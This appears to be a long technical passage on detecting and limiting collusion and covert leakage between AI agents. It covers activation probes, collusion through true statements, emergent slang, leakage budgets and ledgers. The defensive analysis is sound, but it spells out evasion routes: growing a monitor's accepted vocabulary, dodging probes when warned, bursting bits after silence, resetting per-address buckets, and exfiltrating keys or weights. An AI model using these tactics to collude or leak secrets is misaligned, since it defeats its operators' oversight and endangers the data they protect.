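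In deployment, the operator would also have to find the colluders. Colosseum assumes that the auditor knows which agents to suspect, but ten agents can form 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 groups of two or more. Testing every group with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about ten false alarms even if all the agents were honest. The operator could sensibly start with the agents that have the most influence, since coalitions in the hospital simulation achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent in charge of shared resources than when they consisted of ordinary departments. Nakamura and colleagues also found that collusion fell significantly when they audited the private channel or checked the agents' claims against independent information.

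### Detecting collusion from inside the models

The method of Rose and colleagues requires the most access because it reads the agents' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. A probe, a small classifier, learns to tell the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones and gives each agent a score. The method then combines the scores for the whole group.

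Suppose four agents score 3.1, 2.8, 0.2 and −0.1. One way to combine the scores is to take the highest, 3.1. Another is to subtract the average of the lower two from the average of the higher two, which gives 2.95 − 0.05 = 2.9. If the group is merely discussing fraud, all four agents might score close to 3. Using the highest score would raise a false alarm, but the difference would be close to zero. The difference works less well when three of the four collude, because it is designed for exactly two colluders. Rose and colleagues found no single method that was best on every task.

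The NARCBench benchmark trains the probes on committees of four agents that vote between two options. In half of the runs, some agents secretly push for the worse option. The benchmark then tests the probes on other tasks without retraining them. On the blackjack game, where agents collude through a code that a reader can't see, the best method for each of four models ranked a colluding game above an honest one at least 99% of the time. But the test had only 20 honest games, so even a detector that raised no alarm on any of them could have a true false-positive rate of up to 14%.

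### Whether a probe reads the instruction or the decision

In the NARCBench training data, every colluding agent received an instruction to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore tell the two groups apart by detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it.

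The main test has 1,000 committee discussions with attempted collusion and 1,900 without, including 300 with refusers. The table shows how each detector performed before the vote, at a threshold that flags 1% of the discussions without collusion.

| Detector | Attempts caught | Ranks an attempt above a discussion without collusion |
|---|---|---|
| NARCBench's probe recipe | 6% | 78% |
| Reader of each agent's public position | 5% | 68% |
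| Word-count classifier | 20% | 68% |
| Best language-model judge | 25% | 67% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 86% | 99% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 45% | 91% |

The probe recipe from NARCBench couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers at all. The probe that caught 86% also relied mostly on the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing, the probe ranked colluders above refusers only 61% of the time, down from 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. It also flagged 59% of the runs in which the colluders never acted on their instruction.

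For the last probe in the table, every agent received the same instruction and was told the choice was its own, so the probe had to learn to distinguish agents that joined in from agents that refused. It keeps more of its accuracy when the instruction is removed, so the activations do contain some information about the decision. But it isn't yet practical as an alarm, because if one discussion in 1,000 involves collusion, only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

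In Mohsin and Rahman's results, the word-count classifier and the best judge caught four to five times as many collusion attempts as the reader of public positions, using only the text. Agents evidently reveal collusion through more than the side they argue for. Mohsin and Rahman nevertheless treat the reader of public positions as the upper limit for any text monitor, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before the vote.

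An operator who controls the prompts can find an instruction in them without a probe, so the probe is more useful if the instruction might come from elsewhere, such as a poisoned web page or tampering with the model. In another experiment, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of colluding into the model instead of giving an instruction. The instruction-reading probe still ranked these agents above honest ones more than 99% of the time. But at its original threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of the harmless groups, so an operator would need to recalibrate the threshold for each new use.

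Probes also catch fewer collusion attempts when agents know about them. With the threshold unchanged, one version of the detector caught 87% of attempts by unsuspecting agents, 71% when a prompt warned the agents about the monitor, and 55% when the prompt also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Agents trained against the probe might evade it even more often.

It is unclear how well any of this applies to collusion that develops without an instruction. Rose and colleagues found that only 2 of 229 groups that colluded this way mentioned the coordination in their messages, and the researchers' probes worked only partly. In another set of uninstructed cases, where the agents colluded openly in the channel, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing, while a simple word-count classifier ranked the cases correctly 89% of the time. An operator with access to the activations should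 therefore still read the messages.

### Collusion through true statements

Agents can also collude without a code, using only true statements that anyone can read. Suppose a supplier made 97 of its last 100 deliveries on time. Three reviewing agents are colluding to get the supplier replaced, so each describes a different late delivery. All three reports are accurate, but a manager who reads them will conclude that the supplier is unreliable.

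In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that this works on language models. Colluding agents posted true information about real rumours in public channels, and other agents drew the false conclusions the colluders intended. The success rate reached 74.4% for proprietary models and 70.6% for open-weight models. Reasoning models were more susceptible, perhaps because they are better at connecting unrelated facts. The misled agents then passed on their conclusions in good faith, and more than 60% of the time these conclusions deceived the models judging them.

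A test for hidden codes would not detect this collusion, because the statements mean exactly what they appear to mean. Paraphrasing would preserve their meaning, and a fact-checker would approve each one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this as a general feature of attacks on agents, in which harm comes from a combination of authorised actions and not from any single one.

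The defence has to examine which facts the agents select. In the delivery example, a monitor with access to the records can calculate that every delivery in the reports was late, compared with 3% of all deliveries. It can then add the overall figure to what the manager sees. This corrects the impression without having to prove collusion, which is useful because three honest reviewers might also have written about the problems they remembered. Correcting the impression is harder when no complete record exists, as with breaking news. The operator can at least get the reports from agents with different sources and instructions, and check whether several suddenly start promoting the same conclusion.

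### Shorthand that widens an exemption

Agents that work together for a long time may stop writing ordinary English even if they have nothing to hide. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports on an experiment in which Emergence, a New York AI lab, put agents into simulated societies. Within days the agents had developed their own vocabulary. DeepSeek's models used "forge-smith" for an agent that makes tools for others. Mistral's models used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn each other that their past behaviour would count against them.

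"Emergent" means that nobody told the agents to invent a language. The examples show drift, but not concealment. Readers could work out what "forge-smith" meant, and people also use slang to save words or build a group identity. Frequent use doesn't make a phrase a good code either. If agents repeat "the ledger remembers" out of habit, it carries almost no information.

Shorthand can also appear in a model's written reasoning, which investigators use to find out why an agent misbehaved. *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, read about 1,300 transcripts of such reasoning after the Hugging Face attack. Chris Painter, one of METR's leaders, worries that future transcripts may be unreadable.

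Suppose an output monitor flags unfamiliar terms, and the agents' slang frequently triggers false alarms. To reduce them, the operator has the monitor accept any term after 50 uses. Two colluding agents can now add a term to the accepted set by repeating it 50 times, and each use will look like more harmless slang. If a message has three places for a coined term and the monitor accepts eight terms, the choice of terms can carry 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Once the monitor accepts 64 terms, the choice can carry 18 bits without any change to the rule.

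The operator can avoid this by approving terms one at a time and recording what each one means. The monitor then uses that meaning as the term's canonical form and delivers it in place of the term. An unapproved term can go to a reviewer, who has to decide on it only once. The monitor should also keep comparing messages with a fixed sample from before the agents began working together, since a baseline updated with newer messages would hide gradual changes.

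The operator can measure the steganographic gap in such a group by using a new copy of the model, with no history in the group, as the trusted model. A gap could come from honest shorthand or from a code, and the operator should ask for a translation in either case. Periodically clearing the agents' memory removes conventions they have built up, but also erases useful knowledge about the work. It is less effective against a code that the agents can reinvent, since copies of the same model may find the same choices obvious again.

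## Setting a leakage budget and keeping to it

Some capacity will remain after an operator has narrowed the exemptions, added a paraphraser and set up a detector, and the operator has to decide how much is acceptable. A leakage budget is a stated limit on how many bits may leave unexamined over a period, such as 100 bits a day. Anyone who wants a new exemption then has to show that it and the existing ones together stay within the limit.

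### Working back from the secret

The right limit depends on what the operator is protecting. Dividing the size of a secret by the leak rate gives the amount of text a sender needs. At 0.02 bits per token, the rough estimate for seeded replay, a 256-bit key takes 256 / 0.02 = 12,800 tokens:

| Secret | Size in bits | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit login code | 20 | 1,000 |
| Cryptographic key | 256 | 12,800 |
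| 10,000 customer records of 100 bytes each | 8 million | 400 million |
| One-terabyte model | 8 trillion | 400 trillion |

An agent that writes a thousand short reports a day, or about 300,000 tokens, could leak 6,000 bits a day at 0.02 bits per token. That is enough for 23 keys. Leaking the customer records would take almost four years, and leaking the model would take more than three million years, so this rate is harmless for the model but far too high for the key.

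A large commercial service sends much more text. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take 200 days. They assume a terabyte of traffic a day, of which an intruder could use 0.5%, or 5 gigabytes, under seeded replay.

This calculation treats every byte of text as a byte of hidden data, which slightly overstates how fast the intruder could steal the weights. If a token averages four characters, a terabyte of text is about 250 billion tokens. At 16 bits per token, the theft takes two days without the check, and at the measured limit of 0.08 bits per token it takes 400 days. But the intruder could also compress the weights before sending them. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 usually leaves a model that works almost as well, and it would reduce the estimate from 200 to 400 days to 50 to 100 days.

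Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast leak ends before anyone can respond, for instance when 10,000 servers each send one ten-thousandth of the weights. A leak over days or weeks gives security staff time to step in. A leak over months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. A leakage budget for model weights should aim for the slowest. Keys don't go out of date by themselves, so the operator has to replace them.

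A sender rarely needs to leak the whole secret, because the attacker can search for the rest. An attacker who can test 2⁶⁰ keys needs only 196 bits of a 256-bit key. But if at most 128 bits leak, the chance of guessing a randomly generated 256-bit key in one try is no more than 1 in 2¹²⁸, whatever the leaked bits reveal about it. A sensible limit on total leakage while such a key is in use is therefore 128 bits.

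Other secrets contain less information than they appear to. An agent needs to leak only 20 bits to reveal a key derived from a six-digit PIN, and a single bit to reveal whether a merger will go ahead. No practical budget protects secrets this small, so the operator should keep them away from the agent.

Setting a looser limit and relying on a detector to catch the sender in time would be risky, even with the sequential test for seeded replay. On one of the models that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried, a sender could get an estimated 2,100 bits, or eight keys, past the test (0.03 bits per token over 250 responses of about 280 tokens). The true figure could be higher, because the experiment ended before the test had caught anyone. A service that sends 10,000 responses a day would send 250 in 36 minutes.

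### The Orange Book and the short-message problem

In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense included rough thresholds for covert channels in the Orange Book, its criteria for secure computers. The department considered 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed, and considered rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Where possible, it also wanted operators to be able to audit any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

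| Rate | Status in the Orange Book | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | High | 2.6 seconds | about 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | Below this, usually acceptable | 4.3 minutes | about 250,000 years |
| 0.1 bits per second | Above this, auditing recommended | 43 minutes | about 2.5 million years |

The thresholds reflected the hardware of the time and the fact that closing a channel often slowed the computer down for everyone. They did not depend on the size of the secret. A channel just below the auditing threshold could leak 33 keys a day, but even one at the "high" rate would be too slow to threaten a large model.

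In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) raised the more basic objection that capacity describes the long run, and a short message may get out long before then. In their example, a channel takes one clock tick to send its first bit, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate n / (2ⁿ − 1) falls towards zero, and the capacity is exactly zero. Yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks.

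They therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity, in which the operator specifies how long a message they will tolerate, in what time, and with what accuracy. Accuracy matters because a damaged secret may still be useful. If 2% of the bits in a 256-bit key are wrong, or about five bits, a computer can try all of the roughly nine billion ways to choose which five. If 10% are wrong, there are about 2¹¹⁸ ways, which is too many to try.

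Under this criterion, a monthly average is a poor budget. An agent limited to an average of 10 bits a day could send nothing for 29 days and then 300 bits, more than a whole key, on the last day.

Moskowitz and Kang also show that reducing a channel's capacity can make a system harder for honest users. In their example, a database accepts an update only if every user approves, and a spy with access to secret data sends a 1 by vetoing or a 0 by approving. The system can obscure this signal by adding random vetoes. With 13 other users who each veto 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. But when nobody is spying, an honest user needs almost five attempts, on average, to get an update accepted. Moskowitz and Kang conclude that practical high-security systems can never be completely free of covert channels. DST Group, Australia's defence research agency,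 finds this argument reasonable and adds that eliminating the channels would carry significant operational costs.

### Adding up messages, agents and destinations

The operator can calculate the most bits each message can carry by counting the accepted outputs, then add these limits together. If an agent sends two messages and can choose each from eight phrases, there are 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairs, which carry at most 3 + 3 = 6 bits. This limit holds even if the agent chooses the second phrase based on the first or switches codes halfway through, because there are still only 64 possible pairs.

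The general rule is the chain rule for mutual information. If S is the secret and E₁ to E_T are the messages, then

I(S; E₁, …, E_T) = I(S; E₁) + I(S; E₂ | E₁) + … + I(S; E_T | E₁, …, E_{T−1}).

Each term is the amount a message adds to the leak for someone who has already seen the earlier messages. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* uses this rule to prove that if the terms are at most b₁, b₂ and so on, the total leak is at most b₁ + b₂ + …, even when the agents adapt to what they have already sent.

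Each message's leakage limit has to hold given the earlier messages, and testing each message separately can miss leaks that depend on them. Suppose an agent tosses a coin and reports the result in its first message. In the second, it repeats the result if a secret bit is 0 and reverses it if the bit is 1. Each message alone looks like a coin toss, but comparing the two reveals the secret bit. Counting accepted outputs avoids this problem. Each message has two accepted outputs, so the count allows one bit per message and two for the pair. If earlier messages can enlarge the accepted set, for example by adding terms to a list, the operator should use the largest size the set could reach.

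Leakage also adds up across agents. If ten agents may each leak one bit an hour, together they can leak 240 bits a day, almost a 256-bit key. Each could send a different part of the key, so a limit that looks strict for one agent may be much too loose for the group. Leakage adds up across destinations too, because a receiver who watches a project page, a mailing list and a support forum can combine what arrives at all three.

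An operator could set separate budgets for two groups of agents that have no secrets in common and can't communicate with each other. Those conditions are hard to guarantee because agents often share files, memory or tools, so a single budget for all agents is the safer starting point.

### Enforcing the limit with a ledger

Metere's monitor keeps a capacity ledger, similar to a leaky bucket, for each destination. The ledger holds an allowance of bits that refills at a fixed rate up to a maximum. A scanner estimates how many hidden bits each message could carry, and the monitor subtracts that number from the allowance. If the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

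The size of the bucket matters as much as the refill rate. Suppose both are 100 bits, with the refill spread over a day. An agent that starts with a full bucket can send 100 bits at once and another 100 as the bucket refills, or 200 in the first day. For a 256-bit key, this leaves only 56 bits to guess, few enough for a brute-force search. The safe rule is

bucket size + refill rate × lifetime of the key ≤ limit.

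If a key lasts a day and the limit is 100 bits, the operator could use a bucket of 40 bits that refills at 60 bits a day. It could also fill the bucket with 100 bits whenever the key changes and add nothing in between.

Separate accounts for each destination don't limit the total leakage. An agent that can write to 50 addresses has 50 buckets, and one that can invent new addresses has an unlimited number. Metere limits the number of accounts so that an attacker can't fill the monitor's memory. But if the monitor makes room by deleting old accounts, an agent could flood it with new addresses until the monitor deleted the agent's empty bucket, then start again with a full one. A second bucket that covers all destinations prevents both problems.

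The monitor also needs to subtract the right number of bits. Metere's scanner deliberately overestimates by subtracting 6 bits per character for text that looks like base64, and Metere acknowledges that this can penalise harmless attachments and random identifiers. If the scanner mistook a 40-character commit identifier for base64, it would subtract 240 bits, though the identifier can carry at most 160. If the monitor had filled in the identifier itself, the correct deduction would be zero. The operator should therefore base the deduction for an exempt output on the count for that rule, whatever the string looks like. An exempt output can skip the alarm but must still pass through the ledger, or the budget will leave out the channel it was meant to limit.

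The scanner and the limits also start in Metere's trial mode. The trial should have a fixed end date, because the budget does not limit leakage until the operator enforces it.

When the allowance runs out, the monitor has to act before the next message is sent, because a warning afterwards can't recover the leaked bits. It can delay the message if the message will still be useful once the allowance has refilled. Cancelling the message is safer but loses honest work. A third option is to send a version that leaves the agent no choice over the content. For example, the monitor could replace an extract from a log with a reference number that it generates itself, and hold the extract for a reviewer. The reviewer wouldn't be able to detect a hidden message by reading the extract, so they should choose an extract independently or leave it out.

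An intruder who controls one agent could use up a shared allowance to block the others. Urgent messages, such as safety alerts, should therefore have a fixed form that uses almost none of the allowance. If the ledger fails, the monitor should act as if the allowance had run out. Metere's monitor similarly blocks a message if one of its enforcing stages crashes.

A shared allowance can also become a covert channel. One agent could use it up to send a 1 or leave it unused to send a 0, and another would read the bit from whether its own message went out on time. Moskowitz and Kang describe a similar leak through the timing of acknowledgements. They propose a buffer, the pump, that waits a random time based on recent response times before it confirms each message. With a ledger, it is simpler to give each agent a fixed share of the total that the others can't use. Some shares will go unused,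 but the agents can no longer signal through the allowance.

### Choosing among four exemptions

Suppose a software team has agents that can read a 256-bit signing key, which the team replaces every night. The leakage limit is 128 bits per key. The team sets aside 28 bits for channels it hasn't counted, which leaves 100 bits a day for exemptions.

The agents contribute to three kinds of public message: a daily report with up to 100 entries, replies to customers' support tickets, and two scheduled summaries. Templates that the agents can't change supply most of the text. The code repository is private. Reviewers get 144 false alarms a day from four kinds of content, and someone has proposed an exemption for each:

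- Commit identifiers. Each entry in the report has one. The proposed rule accepts any 40 lowercase hexadecimal characters, which carry 160 bits. Under a narrower rule, the monitor fills in the identifier itself, and the server completes each commit with a random value, so the agent has no influence on it.
- Extracts from error logs. Up to 12 ticket replies a day contain one. The proposed rule accepts any 200 characters from a set of 64, which carry 1,200 bits. The narrower rule accepts one of the 64 lines that the server recorded for that error, which carries 6 bits.
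- Charts. Each summary has one, with 20 bars and 100 possible heights, which carry 133 bits. Under the narrower rule, the charting program takes its numbers directly from the source data, and the agent only picks one of four charts, which carries 2 bits.
- Links to documentation. Any entry in the report can have one. The proposed rule accepts any address on the documentation site with 50 free characters, which carry 300 bits. The narrower rule accepts only the site's 1,023 existing pages. With the option of no link, there are 1,024 choices, which carry 10 bits.

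The numbers are invented, but the calculation is the one a real team would do:

| Exemption | False alarms removed a day | Bits a day as proposed | Bits a day after narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit identifiers | 100 | 16,000 | 0 |
| Log extracts | 12 | 14,400 | 72 |
| Charts | 2 | 266 | 4 |
| Documentation links | 30 | 30,000 | 1,000 |

The bit count for links assumes that all 100 entries have one, although honest agents add only about 30 links a day. An agent that wants to leak the key can use an exemption as often as the rule permits, so the operator has to measure leakage by the number of permitted uses, even though the number of false alarms depends on honest use.

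None of the four exemptions fits the leakage budget as proposed. Once the team has narrowed them, it can rank them by how many false alarms they remove per bit of leakage they allow. The exemption for commit identifiers allows no leakage. The exemption for charts removes one false alarm for every 2 bits, the one for log extracts removes one for every 6, and the one for links removes one for every 33. The first three exemptions together allow 76 bits and remove 114 of the 144 false alarms. Without the link exemption, reviewers still have to check about 30 links a day.

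The remaining 24 bits don't buy much. If the monitor allows one link per report, the agent can put any of 1,023 links in any of 100 entries, or add none, which carries

log₂(1 + 100 × 1,023) ≈ 16.6 bits

and saves one false alarm. Allowing two links would carry about 32 bits and exceed the budget. The choice of entry accounts for a large part of these figures, and a count of the pages alone would miss it. The team should leave the 24 bits unspent.

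Replacing the key more often wouldn't bring the links within the budget either, because the whole report goes out at once and could carry 1,000 bits about a single key. The team would have to reduce the choice of links, perhaps by having the monitor select the page that matches each error.

A ranking by false alarms per bit counts all false alarms equally. But checking a link might take ten seconds and checking a log extract ten minutes. The 12 extracts would then take two hours of a reviewer's day, and the 30 links only five minutes. The team could rank by minutes saved instead.

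The ranking also doesn't account for real alarms that an exemption would suppress. Error logs sometimes contain passwords in plain text. An exemption for log lines could let a password through without any hidden code, so the monitor should still search those lines for known secrets.

The ranking also doesn't consider who can see the output. Fewer people see a reply to one customer than see the daily report, but an accomplice can open tickets too, so the limit of 12 replies matters. On a busy day, replies with log extracts beyond that limit would have to go to a reviewer.

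With more exemptions to choose from, the team can also pick the wrong combination by following the ranking. Suppose 100 bits are available. One exemption removes 20 false alarms and uses 60 bits, while two others each remove 16 and use 50 bits. The first removes the most false alarms per bit, but choosing it leaves no room for either of the others. The other two together remove 32 false alarms and use the whole budget. Four exemptions have only 16 possible combinations, so the team can compare them all.

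### Upkeep

A budget is correct only for the rules, agents and secrets that the operator counted. Each exemption should have a named owner who can explain why the team needs it, and a record of the exact rule, its destinations, the maximum uses per day and the bits per use. If the owner leaves the team, someone else should take over the exemption or remove it.

Each exemption should also have an expiry date, after which the monitor resumes raising alarms for the outputs the exemption let through. If the alarms return, the owner can apply for a renewal, and the team can check whether a narrower rule has become possible. If no alarms return, the program that caused them may be gone, and the exemption was leaving a channel open without preventing any false alarms.

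The operator should recount after every change to a rule, template, tool, destination or usage limit, because a small increase per use can add up to a large one per day. For example, doubling a list of commits adds one bit per identifier. Over the 100 entries in a daily report, that adds 100 bits, which is the team's whole allowance for exemptions.

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* describes a safeguard that operators can adapt to enforce recounts. Each message carries a hash of the policy in force, and the system rejects any message whose hash doesn't match the expected one. An operator could store a hash of the exemption rules with each count and have the monitor suspend all exemptions if the current rules no longer match that hash. The hash covers only the files that go into it, so the operator still has to watch for changes elsewhere, such as a private page that becomes public.

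The reserve covers channels that the count leaves out. The same paper's bound on total leakage includes separate terms for timing, tool calls, tokens and actions in the environment. But the theorem assumes that the operator already has valid limits for these, and finding them is harder than adding them up. In the paper's strictest tests, decoders did no better than guessing, yet the estimated mutual information was still 0.0636. Small samples tend to inflate such estimates, so the true leak could be zero. If it were 0.0636 bits per message, a thousand messages a day would leak 64 bits, more than twice the example's reserve.

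Even the example's tightly controlled messages use some of the 28 bits in reserve. The agents can influence how many entries appear in the daily report, and a count from 0 to 100 carries log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. If they can also choose the minute within an hour when each of 12 ticket replies is sent, timing adds 12 × log₂ 60 ≈ 71 bits, which exceeds the reserve. The monitor can prevent this by sending each reply exactly one hour after the ticket arrives, using the first log line if the agent hasn't chosen one by then.

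Coarser timing alone may not be enough. When Metere rounded message send times, about a fifth of the timing channel remained open. Releasing messages at a steady pace reduced the measured capacity to zero but slowed replies.

The operator should replace each key before the agents could leak too much of it within the budget. If the limit is 128 bits per key and the total budget, including the reserve, is 128 bits a day, a key can last one day. At 10 bits a day, it could last 12 days. The same schedule applies to every agent's key, because the agents could use the whole budget to leak any one of them.

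Replacing a key helps only if the agents lose access to the old one. An agent that keeps a copy can send another part of it each day until the attacker can read any recorded traffic that the key protected. The new key must also be independent of the old one, since leaked bits about one key could otherwise reveal the other.

Some secrets stay the same for years, so the leaked bits keep adding up. At 128 bits a day, the file of 10,000 customer records would take 171 years to leak. But a single patient's diagnosis, chosen from a list of 65,536 codes, is 16 bits and could leak on the first day. If the agent doesn't need the diagnosis for its job, the operator should remove the agent's access to it.
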